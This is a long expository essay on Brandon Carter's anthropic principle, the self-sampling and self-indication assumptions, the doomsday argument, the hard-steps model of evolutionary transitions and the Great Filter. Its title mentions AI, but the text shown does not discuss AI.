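# Brandon Carter's anthropic principle, the hard-steps model and how hard AI is

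## Carter's anthropic principle and how to reason from being an observer

The anthropic principle is a rule about evidence. We can only observe the universe from a place and time in which beings like us can exist, and we should allow for that before drawing conclusions about the rest of it. Brandon Carter, an Australian-born theoretical physicist known for work on black holes, named the principle in 1973. Ten years later he applied it to biology, and concluded from the timing of our appearance that evolution probably had to pass at least one very improbable step to produce intelligent life. Other writers have since used the two ideas to argue about why we see no alien civilisations, how long humanity will last, and whether the evolution of human brains shows that human-level AI must be feasible.

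All these arguments depend on observation selection effects, which are biases in evidence that arise because only some situations contain observers. Carter came to the subject through numerical coincidences, which were then fashionable in physics. Bettini recounts in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2004) that Carter surveyed them in a long unpublished manuscript in 1967 and presented a first version of the principle in Princeton in February 1970. He named it in September 1973, at a symposium in Kraków for the 500th birthday of Copernicus.

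In the published talk, *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), Carter described the anthropic principle as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience to the 'Copernican principle'". Copernicus had taught astronomers not to assume that we are at the centre of the universe. Some of their successors extended this into a dogma that our situation cannot be special in any respect. But life needs particular temperatures and a particular chemistry, and the universe changes over time, so we cannot be at a typical point in it.

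### Dirac's coincidence and the weak principle

Carter's main example was a puzzle from the 1930s. The electric attraction between an electron and a proton is roughly 10⁴⁰ times as strong as their gravitational attraction. The visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ protons, the square of that number. The physicist Paul Dirac did not believe this was chance. He assumed that we observe the universe at a random moment in its history, so a relation that holds now should always hold. As the universe expands, more particles come into view, so gravity would have to weaken for the relation to stay true.

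*Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* (Carter 2007) shows in a few lines that the coincidence is really about time. In Planck units, the constant of gravitation, the speed of light and the quantum constant ħ all equal 1, and the proton's mass m is about 10⁻¹⁹. A universe of age t has a density of about 1/t² and a visible mass of about t, so it holds about t/m protons. Dirac's relation puts that number at m⁻⁴, so t ≈ m⁻³, or in Carter's "very round figures" 10⁶⁰. The match is loose, since m = 10⁻¹⁹ gives 10⁵⁷ for m⁻³, but people working on these coincidences accept discrepancies of a few powers of ten.

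Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, pointed out in a lecture of 1958 and a letter to *Nature* in 1961 that Dirac's argument wrongly treated the present as a random moment. Nobody like us could exist until some stars had burned out, because stars make the heavier elements in our bodies. Nor could anyone like us live long after the last stars had burned out. Dicke put these limits at about 1 billion and 10¹⁴ years. According to stellar physics, the lifetime of a typical star, expressed in the same constants, is m⁻³ times a factor of order one. Observers should therefore expect to find Dirac's coincidence even if gravity never changes.

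Dirac admitted he had no decisive argument against this, but he preferred a theory in which habitable planets, and so life, could last forever. Measurements have shown that gravity does not weaken at the rate he predicted.

Carter generalised Dicke's point into the weak anthropic principle. According to this principle, our location in the universe, in time as well as space, is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers".

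### Carter's Bayesian form

The 1974 statement leaves open what one should do with the principle. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, gave it a precise job within Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. Let A and B be rival theories and E the evidence. Let S stand for all the selection conditions, meaning everything that had to be true for us to be in a position to collect E. Then

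P(A | E, S) / P(B | E, S) = [P(E | A, S) / P(E | B, S)] × [P(A | S) / P(B | S)].

Experimenters already put the limits of their instruments into S. Carter's addition was our own limits as living organisms.

His first illustration, which doesn't involve observers, is about wheat vanishing from a barn. Mice and rats seem equally likely culprits. You set a trap and catch a mouse. If you ignore what the trap can catch, this strongly favours mice. But suppose you had only a mousetrap, too small for a rat. Then, unless the barn had hardly any mice, your first catch would be a mouse whichever animal was taking the wheat. The probability of catching a mouse is close to 1 on both theories, so the catch doesn't help you choose between them.

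The same reasoning applies to life on Earth. One theory is that life commonly arises on habitable planets, and another is that it hardly ever does. Earth is the one clearly habitable planet we have examined, and it has life. If astronomers picked a second such planet at random and found life there, that would favour the first theory. Finding life on Earth does not, because the first planet we could inspect had to be an inhabited one, however rare those are. Its probability is 1 under both theories, so it does not help us decide whether life is common or rare, although Carter went on to argue that the timing of our evolution does.

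### The strong principle

The weak principle concerns where we could be in the universe, taking the universe as given. According to Carter's strong principle, the universe, together with its fundamental parameters, must be "such as to admit the creation of observers within it at some stage". Here "must" means that we can infer from our existence that the parameters lie in a range that permits us. Carter gave the example of the force that binds atomic nuclei, which is only just strong enough to do so. If it were somewhat weaker, hydrogen would be the only element, and presumably there would be no observers.

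Readers often see the term "anthropic principle" used for a different doctrine from Carter's. John Barrow and Frank Tipler redefined the weak and strong principles in an influential 1986 book, and their discussion of the strong one included the ideas that the universe has a designer or that observers bring it into being. *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (2021) points out that Carter proposed neither idea.

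A deduction from our existence does not explain why the nuclear force has its strength. Carter wrote in 1974 that, as a last resort, one can explain it by supposing a "world ensemble", a collection of universes with every combination of constants and initial conditions. Observers arise in only some of these universes, and if all of those share a feature, it is no surprise that ours has it. Predicting what most observers would see also requires a way of assigning probabilities across the ensemble. The explanation depends on the ensemble because without it there is nothing to select from. Earman (1987) argued in *The Sap Also Rises* that if there is only one universe, and it was wildly improbable that it would be hospitable to life, no selection principle removes that improbability.

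By 1983 Carter defended the strong principle with less conviction than the weak one. He thought a finished physics might leave no free parameters, and unknown forms of life might tolerate quite different values. He also called the ensemble of universes "not particularly plausible". Physicists later became more receptive to it, and the cosmologist George Ellis (2011) explained why in an editorial note to a reprint of the 1974 paper. The cosmological constant is far smaller than quantum theory suggests, and both inflationary cosmology and string theory seemed to offer ways of producing many universes. Ellis adds that nobody can observe the other universes and that theorists disagree about how to weigh them. Carter's argument about evolution needs only the weak principle.

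### The charge of tautology

The usual complaint about the weak principle is that it is empty, since observers can only find themselves where observers can live. Earman, a philosopher of science, found it hard to read the wording as anything stronger than a tautology, but thought this did no harm. He took the principle to be a special case of an ordinary rule for judging how evidence bears on theories, not a claim about the world or an explanation. The same rule stops someone with a coarse net from concluding that the sea has no small fish. The substance of an anthropic argument lies in the physics, which in Dicke's case meant showing that the coincidence is likely whenever life like ours exists.

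Earman's treatment also exposes a gap in Carter's. If we use all our evidence, it includes the fact L that life like ours exists, and a theory T has to account for both facts together:

P(E, L | T) = P(E | L, T) × P(L | T).

Carter's examples deal with the first factor. The second is the probability that life like ours arises if T is true, which Carter's notation includes in the prior, P(A | S). If two theories differ on this probability, our existence favours the one that makes it higher. The case of life on Earth is therefore less settled than it looked, because whether our existence was more probable if life is common depends on what we count as the evidence. In a large enough universe, it is nearly certain that somebody exists somewhere even if life is rare, but the same reasoning doesn't show that you in particular were nearly certain to exist.

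Carter later took the principle further than Earman's reading allows. In a 2004 talk, *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, he granted that "life only exists where it can survive" is a mere tautology, and restated the principle as a rule about prior probabilities. Under this rule, you treat your situation, within any given model, as equally likely to be that of any observer comparable with yourself. Dirac had in effect spread the probability evenly over all of time instead, and got gravity wrong. Carter's rule is not a tautology, because it leads to different predictions from its rivals. But using it means regarding yourself as a random draw, which is a much larger commitment than allowing for the limits on what you can observe.

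### Two rules for being someone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this commitment the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random member of all actual observers in your reference class, which is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. Bostrom supports the assumption in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) by imagining a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside should be 90 per cent confident of being in a blue cell, and if all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win.

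The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds a step before the sampling. In this step, your existence counts in favour of hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to the number of observers, other things equal.

The doomsday argument, which Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, shows how much that step matters. Suppose you think the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose also that your birth rank, your place in the sequence of all human births, is 100 billion. (Bostrom used 60 billion, but any rank up to 200 billion gives the same result.) Under SSA, the chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and one in 200 trillion if the larger one is. Your rank therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, and your confidence in that total should rise from 50 to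 99.9 per cent. Someone who began with only 5 per cent confidence in it would end with 98 per cent.

For Carter this did not have to mean catastrophe. A long, gentle fall in population would also keep the number of future births down.

With SIA the shift disappears. You were 1,000 times more likely to exist at all if there are 200 trillion humans, and 1,000 times less likely to have this particular rank. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets out the calculation: the two factors cancel exactly, whatever the totals, and the risk of extinction is just what one would estimate from asteroids, wars and the like. (SIA is no guarantee of good news, since the researcher Katja Grace has drawn a pessimistic forecast from it by another route.)

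Each rule has a serious problem. SSA needs a reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In Olum's example, God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten humans, and if it lands tails, God creates the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong in your reference class, you should be 99 per cent sure the coin landed heads, and if they do not, 50 per cent. It is odd that the answer should depend on whether you could have been a chimpanzee when you know that you are not one.

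SIA avoids this problem, but it favors theories with more observers without limit. If one cosmological theory implies a trillion times as many observers as another, SIA makes it a trillion times more credible before any astronomical evidence is considered. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem. SIA even implies certainty that there are infinitely many observers, because any hypothesis with infinitely many observers and a prior above zero outweighs every finite one. Olum accepts the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, according to the annotated *Preprint archive* on Bostrom's website. Bostrom rejects it, but says in the same list that he does not think the doomsday argument is valid either.

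### What became of the doomsday argument

Few recent writers accept the doomsday argument as it stands, but its critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, finds a "crucial flaw" in the Carter–Leslie version and develops a related argument that avoids it, based on how unlikely it is that we are among the most important people who will ever live. Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, holds that the reasoning can work for an outsider who samples a human at random but fails when we apply it to ourselves. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) explores giving up the idea behind SSA, that one should spread belief evenly over the positions one might occupy.

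The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects more simply, in *Reasoning about doom* (2024), that the two totals in the example are not the only possibilities. He starts with equal prior probability on every total up to 10¹⁰⁰. After accounting for birth rank, the probability of each total is inversely proportional to its size, but there are so many more large totals than small ones that the chance of humanity ending before it reaches a thousand times the number of people born so far is only about 3 per cent.

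But that prior is very optimistic. If we instead give equal weight to each power of ten, a common choice when we don't know even the scale of a quantity, the chance of a total more than a thousand times your birth rank falls to one in a thousand. The result therefore depends mostly on the prior. Schwarz's other point seems to me stronger in practice. We know a great deal about humanity besides our birth rank, including how its population has grown, and the calculation should include all of that too.

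In the newest treatment, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) condition on two facts, that a person with exactly your memories exists and that you are that person out of everyone who exists. This keeps the doomsday factor of 1/N, where N is the total number of humans, so futures with very many people lose some credibility. They also argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is at least as wide as the question. For instance, widening it from *Homo sapiens* to the whole genus *Homo* only adds another unknown, the fraction of the genus that is *sapiens*. Olum's coin is a harder case, because the toss itself determines what fraction of the occupants are human. Their rule seems to put the chimpanzees in the class, and so to give the 99 per cent that Olum thinks absurd.

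Their method does give a clear answer on life elsewhere. Suppose the universe has a million habitable sites, and observers arise at each with some unknown probability. A person who had spent a lifetime in a jail cell, and who counted only the fact that someone with their memories exists, much as SIA would, could become 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one habitable planet in a thousand. Once Brewer and colleagues add the second fact, that conclusion no longer follows. The person's existence is then evidence only against probabilities well below one in a million, at which the universe would probably have contained no observers. Above that level it favours no value over another, which is very nearly what Carter said in 1983.

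## The hard-steps model of how intelligence evolved

We can learn little about how common life is from the mere fact that Earth has it. Carter thought we could learn more from how long evolution took to produce us, which was about 4 billion years. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years. In 1983 Carter took that as the habitable window, the total time a planet can support the life in question. Humans therefore appeared a little before the halfway point of the window.

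Carter found it suspicious that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is comparable to the Sun's lifetime. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun lasts as long as it does because gravity is weak, so the two have no obvious connection. The intrinsic waiting time for intelligence is the average time evolution would need on a planet that stayed habitable forever. Before looking at the evidence, we should expect this time to be either far shorter or far longer than the period a planet actually stays habitable, since a near match would be an unlikely coincidence.

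The intrinsic wait is the average time intelligent observers would take to evolve if their planet stayed habitable indefinitely. If it were much shorter than the time planets actually stay habitable, we would find ourselves on a young Earth, unless something had delayed evolution, and Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have. If it is much longer, most planets become uninhabitable before observers evolve, and observers exist only on the rare planets where evolution went unusually fast. Evolution that is much faster than necessary is rarer still, so most observers appear after a good part of the habitable period has passed, as we did. Carter concluded that the intrinsic wait is probably much longer than 10 billion years, and that civilisations like ours are very rare even if planets like Earth are common.

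Evolution has been slow even though natural selection is fast. Carter calculated that a trait with a breeding advantage of about 1 per cent could spread through the human population in well under 100,000 years. If selection had pushed steadily towards humans, our evolution would have been tens of thousands of times quicker. But selection favours whatever works in current conditions, which keep changing, so Carter treated long-term progress as a series of waits for chance events.

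### The arithmetic

A hard step is a development that intelligent life requires but that is expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. The model leaves out easier steps, such as the evolution of eyes, because they are almost certain to happen within that time.

Suppose a hard step happens at a constant rate λ. Its chance of having happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. With n hard steps we multiply n such terms, so the chance of completing them all grows as tⁿ. (If the steps must come in a fixed order, the chance is smaller by a factor of n!, but it grows with time in the same way.)

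Now consider only the planets that complete all n steps within a window of length T. Dividing the chance of finishing by t by the chance of finishing by T cancels the rates:

P(finished by t, given finished by T) = (t/T)ⁿ.

On these lucky planets, a hard step is about equally likely to fall at any moment in the window, so the n steps are like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, which are the n waits and the time left at the end. The average length of each piece is T/(n + 1).

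The time remaining on Earth is therefore evidence about the number of hard steps. The table compares Carter's original window with a shorter one of 5.6 billion years, with our arrival set at 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed.

| Hard steps | Mean time left, T = 10 | Chance of finishing by 4.5, T = 10 | Mean time left, T = 5.6 | Chance of finishing by 4.5, T = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 45% | 2.8 | 80% |
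| 2 | 3.3 | 20% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4% | 1.1 | 42% |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.4% | 0.7 | 22% |

(Times are in billions of years.)

With 5.5 billion of 10 billion years left, one or two hard steps are plausible, but four are unlikely. Carter was surprised to get so few, because the fossil record seems to show a long series of advances leading to humans, with one comparable to the placenta every hundred million years or so. He saw two possible explanations and preferred the second. The first was that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before the Sun ran out of hydrogen. The second was that most of the apparent advances were incidental and intelligence could have arisen without them, perhaps in an animal that laid eggs.

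Climate research has favoured the first. The Sun is slowly brightening, and by the 1990s modellers expected this to end complex life in roughly another billion years. That estimate gives the shorter window in the table, and four steps fit it best.

But a single arrival date is weak evidence for the number of hard steps. With T = 5.6, we would have a 22 per cent chance of arriving as early as we did if there were seven hard steps, and a 20 per cent chance of arriving as late as we did if there were only one. The length of the window is also uncertain. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites models that put the end of the biosphere, or at least of most land plants, between 1 and 1.9 billion years away. At the upper end of that range, the best fit drops to two or three steps.

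### What the timing cannot show

The economist Robin Hanson uses an analogy to show how the dates of evolutionary steps can hide how hard the steps were. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, imagines that you have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each, so on average they would take about 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. You will almost certainly fail. In the rare cases where you succeed, the first two locks take about 35 seconds and 4½ minutes on average, and the third takes 12 minutes. The fourth and fifth take about 14 minutes each, with another 14 minutes left over at the end. You couldn't tell from these times that the fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth.

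So the dates give a rough limit on the number of hard steps but almost no information about how hard each one was, and the rarity of intelligent life depends on that difficulty. Four steps that each need a hundred times the window would all succeed on at most one planet in 100 million. If each needed a million times the window, the figure would be one in 10²⁴, but observers on the successful planets would see the same history. Some requirements, such as forming around a suitable star, leave no trace in the timing at all because a planet has only one chance to meet them.

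### Counting the steps

Later papers estimated the number of steps from the dates of past transitions as well as from the habitable time Earth has left. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, derived a probability distribution for the date of each step and estimated fewer than ten steps, with four as the best guess. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, raised his estimate to five if all our evolution took place on Earth, or six if life began on Mars. The six are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and ourselves. Hanson had earlier suggested seven to nine steps, typically 0.3 billion years apart. If so, Earth should have about 0.3 billion habitable years left, well short of what climate models now indicate. But the scatter in the model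 is too wide for this mismatch to refute his estimate.

The even spacing of candidate steps in the fossil record is probably poor evidence for the hard-steps model. Mills and colleagues surveyed the published lists and found five favourite candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, and Hanson calculated that individual gaps should scatter by at least 76 per cent of the mean, which is more than these do. The gaps are probably so regular because several authors looked for evenly spaced transitions when choosing their candidates.

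All these counts also assume that life keeps each step it has taken. In 2022 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall modeled catastrophes that can undo steps. In their model, life on the successful planets has to advance quickly between catastrophes, so hard steps can come in rapid succession. A count that relies on even spacing may therefore be too low.

### Estimating the rates

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues chose four transitions (life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) and used their dates to estimate how long each should be expected to take, rather than assuming that the steps were hard and counting them.

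They began with a prior that gave equal weight to every order of magnitude for each waiting time, from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, to 10¹⁰ billion years. For each combination of waiting times, they calculated the probability of the actual dates and divided it by the probability that all four transitions would finish while the Earth was habitable. This allows for the selection effect, since nobody would be here to collect the dates if the transitions had not finished.

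A transition that took a billion years probably doesn't have an expected time of a hundred million, so short expected times fit the evidence badly. Longer ones fit well, and beyond a certain point their length makes no difference to the fit. The prior gave an 18 per cent probability to transition rates at which intelligence would have more than a 1 per cent chance of evolving in time. Updating on dates of 3.8 billion years ago for life, 1.8 billion for complex cells and 1.2 billion for sex reduced that probability to 0.03 per cent. About 89 per cent of the probability went to rates at which the chance was below one in 10²⁴, a number roughly equal to the number of stars in the observable universe.

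I would not take the last figure as a measurement. We cannot tell from the dates whether the expected wait was long or absurdly long, so the weight on absurdly long waits comes from the prior's upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how far the limit would have to fall to change the result. The prior would have to exclude expected times above about 16 billion years for every transition to put even 10 per cent of the weight on a better than 10 per cent chance of intelligence. They consider that too strict, given how little we know about, for instance, how the first cells assembled. Their defence is reasonable, but it rests on biochemistry rather than on the dates. The result also depends on the choice of anthropic rule. SIA favours rates that produce many observers, and under it the same data suggest that intelligence evolves readily.

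Another dispute is whether intelligence requires the transitions that happened on Earth. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that intelligence must be improbable because only one of some 50 billion species evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that many different routes, each unlikely, could add up to a good chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if easier routes were available, most observers would have evolved through one, so we should expect our own history to look easier. This argument works only if we are typical observers, as SSA assumes.

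Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same reasoning to make a prediction that astronomers can check. Red dwarf stars last about a trillion years, roughly a hundred times as long as the Sun. If planets around red dwarfs were as habitable as planets like ours, they should produce far more observers, because the chance of completing the steps rises so steeply with time. Yet we orbit a different kind of star, so they predict that something makes red dwarf planets worse for complex life by a factor of more than 10,000.

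### Was the first step hard?

There is now fairly good evidence that the origin of life was not a hard step. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to about 4.2 billion years ago, only 0.2 billion years after the first oceans. If life had started late, we might not have had time to evolve, which makes its early start less surprising. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping 2025) allows for this and derives minimum odds of T/2t in favour of a rapid origin, where t is the delay before the first sign of life. With T = 5.3 billion years and t = 0.2 billion years, the odds are 13 to 1. Using the oldest fossils, which are 3.7 billion years old, gives odds of only about 4 to 1.

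Kipping notes that the result depends on the new date, and that planets like Earth may themselves be rare. The calculation also treats everything after the origin of life as a single process. In Carter's model with two hard steps, the first happens within 0.2 billion years in about 7 per cent of successful cases, which agrees with Kipping's odds. With five hard steps, the share rises to about 17 per cent, and the odds favouring an easy origin fall to about 6 to 1. This is still evidence for an easy origin, but not enough to convince someone who starts out thinking a slow one much more likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a prior that allows for enormous waits, so they would want to see life within about 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable before ruling out an extremely rare origin.

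In the newest attempt to identify the hard steps, *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) pick out the genetic code and symbolic language, much the same pair that Carter suggested in 1983. They base this choice on how codes develop rather than on dates. A code is useless without machinery to read it, and in a cell the code itself contains the instructions for building that machinery, so the two must develop together. Similarly, a symbol is useless until other people interpret it in the same way. Prokopenko and colleagues analyse both cases with game theory and argue that the route to a shared code is narrow and that small errors tend to push a population off it.

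This is a conjecture, and it gives no waiting times. It also fits poorly with Kipping's result. All known life uses essentially the same genetic code, so the last common ancestor must already have had it. If the 4.2-billion-year date holds, the code took at most 0.2 billion years to appear. Language doesn't raise this problem, because it came at the end.

### A clock set by oxygen

Mills and colleagues return to the possibility that Carter dismissed. They propose that there may be no hard steps, and that conditions on the Earth's surface delayed evolution.

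First they question the main evidence that the candidate steps were improbable, which is that each seems to be an evolutionary singularity, a development that happened only once in the history of life. Each may have happened more often, with the other instances leaving no trace. Plants and algae, for instance, get their photosynthetic organelles from a bacterium that an ancestor took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with half a million species of land plant. If that small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed it.

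A development may also happen only once because the first lineage to achieve it prevents others from doing so. Early photosynthesising bacteria could have outcompeted any later lineage before it got the chemistry right. The oxygen these bacteria released also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life could not easily begin again. Complex multicellular bodies, by contrast, have evolved in at least four lineages besides animals.

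One explanation for our late arrival is that the Earth was unfit for us until recently. The atmosphere held almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Complex cells probably needed between 0.001 and 0.4 per cent of today's level, which rules them out for about the first half of the Earth's history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its modern level only about 0.4 billion years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history to date had passed.

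Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and the two halves of their argument differ in strength. The first half removes a reason for thinking the steps were improbable, but it doesn't show that they were probable. If the first lineage to evolve a trait blocks its rivals from evolving it too, the trait will arise only once, whether it took a million years to evolve or depended on a lucky accident.

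The second half is stronger. If the window for humans opened 0.4 billion years ago and closes 1.1 billion years from now, we arrived about a quarter of the way through it. The chance of arriving so early is 27 per cent if there was one hard step within that window, and 7 per cent if there were two. So the timing offers little support for a run of hard steps between the first land animals and humans. It doesn't show how hard the earlier steps were, including whatever produced the oxygen.

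In 2007, Carter treated the rise of oxygen as a product of evolution. In his account, sexual reproduction led to more varied life, more dead matter was buried before it could recombine with oxygen, and oxygen built up. The wait for oxygen is then part of the wait for a hard step. Mills and colleagues accept that if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, a version of the model with "geologic hard steps" would survive. They doubt that it was, because in some models of the Earth's chemistry oxygen eventually reaches modern levels once photosynthesis exists.

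But this leaves Carter's original puzzle of why rocks, oceans and microbes took about 4 billion years to make the air breathable, when the Sun keeps the Earth habitable for between 5 and 6 billion years in total. If most planets like Earth need far longer, oxygenation is a hard step. If they typically need about as long as the Earth did, the similarity between the two timescales is an unexplained coincidence. If they are usually much faster, the Earth was unusually slow. A physical link between the timescales would remove the problem, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio has proposed one in which the growth of a protective ozone layer depends on how the star evolves. Without such a link, Mills and colleagues have explained what delayed evolution, but not why the delay lasted for most of the Earth's habitable lifetime.

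They suggest that telescopes could help decide the matter by examining the atmospheres of rocky planets around other stars. If the origin of life is hard, signs of life should be rare. If life is easy but photosynthesis or oxygenation is hard, many planets should resemble the early Earth, with life but little oxygen, and few should resemble the modern Earth. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on planets old enough to have developed them, and so should signs of technology. Finding many oxygen-rich planets would rule out the early candidates for hard steps, but it would not show that complex cells or language are easy, since bacteria can fill an atmosphere with oxygen by themselves.

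## The Great Filter and what selection effects say about human survival

Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, so other civilisations have had plenty of time to arise and spread across it. Nobody has found any sign of one. This mismatch is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the question over lunch with colleagues in 1950.

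Crossing the galaxy would not take long by astronomical standards. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, imagines robotic probes that land, mine the local rock and build copies of themselves to send further out. The galaxy is 100,000 light years across, so at a tenth of the speed of light the probes would reach every planet within a couple of million years. At a hundredth, they would need about twenty million. A single civilisation that launched such probes would be enough to fill the galaxy, even if many others preferred to stay at home.

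Hanson concluded in 1998 that something must make it very unlikely for dead matter to lead to a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. He called this obstacle the Great Filter and listed nine steps on the way:

1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that reproduces itself, such as RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
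8. our present stage
9. an explosion of colonisation

The list isn't complete, but the real path must include either one very improbable step or several moderately improbable ones, because none of the roughly 10²¹ stars in our past universe seems to have led to step nine. Hanson gives an example with nine hard biological steps, each with an expected wait of about thirty billion years, which he treats as roughly a 1 per cent chance of success. He also assumes that only 1 per cent of stars are suitable and that a civilisation like ours has a 1 per cent chance of not destroying itself. Together, these eleven factors give each star a 1 in 10²² chance, which is low enough to explain why none seems to have led to step nine.

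### Why an easy past is bad news

We can estimate roughly how large the whole filter is from the absence of visible civilisations, but not how much of it we have already passed. If the steps behind us were easier, the ones ahead must be harder. *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010) shows that our prospects are poor even if only a small part of the filter remains. We can see more than 10²⁰ old stars but no interstellar civilisation, so the chance that a star produces one is at most about one in 10²⁰. If a tenth of that filter, measured in powers of ten, is still ahead of us, our own chance of producing one is below one in 10², or 1 per cent.

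A civilization can fail to spread without going extinct. Interstellar travel may be much harder than it looks, in which case humanity could survive for a very long time around the Sun.

For the same reason, Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be sterile. If life had begun independently on two planets around one star, it would presumably have begun on millions across the galaxy, so its origin could not be the filter. Fossils of more complex life would be worse news because they would rule out more of the past steps. If you think the filter is equally likely to be at the origin of life, at complex cells, at human-like intelligence or in our future, microbes on Mars would raise the probability that it is in our future from 25 to 33 per cent, and fossil animals would raise it to 50 per cent. This reasoning holds only if Martian life began separately. Rocks have travelled between the two planets,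 and if Martian microbes shared an ancestor with us, we would learn almost nothing from them about how easily life begins.

Doubts about the hard-steps model have a similar effect. If Mills and colleagues are right that our evolution may have involved no hard steps, and the silence is real, more of the filter has to lie ahead. But some of it could still be behind us, for example in the need for a suitable star, which we can't assess from the dates of evolutionary events.

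### Is the silence surprising?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that searches can so far detect signs of technology from only a tiny fraction of the stars in our galaxy, so we can't rule out civilisations that send a few radio signals and stay at home. This weakens Hanson's original argument less, because it concerned civilisations that rebuild their surroundings. If one of those had surrounded nearby stars with solar collectors, the stars' light would look different, and the civilisation would probably have colonised the Solar System too. Hanson considered the idea that aliens keep us in a nature reserve, but thought that leaving every galaxy looking untouched would take remarkable coordination.

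Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in 2018 that there was never a Fermi paradox to explain. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of planets with life and the time a civilisation lasts. People usually put a single best guess into the equation for each factor, but some factors are extremely uncertain. Xu writes in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that Sandberg and colleagues suggest our uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 powers of ten.

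As a simplified example, suppose you think it equally likely that life begins on one suitable planet in ten or on one in 10³⁰. You then think there is a 50 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, so you should not be surprised to find it empty, even though the average of the two rates, about one in twenty, suggests a crowded galaxy.

The same uncertainty limits what we can learn about our future from the silence. Suppose you start with a 50 per cent probability on an early filter, 10 per cent on a late one and 40 per cent on no filter at all. The silence rules out the last possibility, but the probability of a late filter rises only to 17 per cent. Whenever you start with 50 per cent on an early filter, the silence less than doubles your probability of a late one. This is a good answer to the simple argument from silence, but it depends on giving an early filter a substantial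 probability, and one of the rules for anthropic reasoning makes that difficult.

### Grace's argument from SIA

In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) combined the Great Filter with the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. An early filter could mean that one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and all of those go on to spread through space. A late filter could mean that every planet reaches our stage, but only one in a billion spreads through space.

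Both hypotheses predict the same number of spreading civilisations, so the silence doesn't favour either. But a billion times as many civilisations reach our stage if the filter is late, so SIA favours a late filter by a billion to one. If you initially thought a late filter was a million times less likely than an early one, you would now think it was a thousand times more likely.

The real shift would be smaller than in this example, because if every planet produced a civilisation, we would probably have noticed others. SIA favours the largest number of civilisations compatible with what we see.

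People who adopt SIA to escape the doomsday argument therefore face another pessimistic forecast. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson accepted that SIA and a great filter together imply doom. Grace later argued, in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, that we should expect larger future filters whichever of the popular rules is right. Under one of these rules, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, you ask how likely it is that anyone at all has exactly your experiences. A larger population at our stage makes that more likely, so this rule usually agrees with SIA.

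The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) supports Grace's conclusion less reliably. If the reference class includes our descendants, SSA favours a filter that would limit their numbers, which is essentially the doomsday argument. It provides little evidence about filters that come after the last members of the class.

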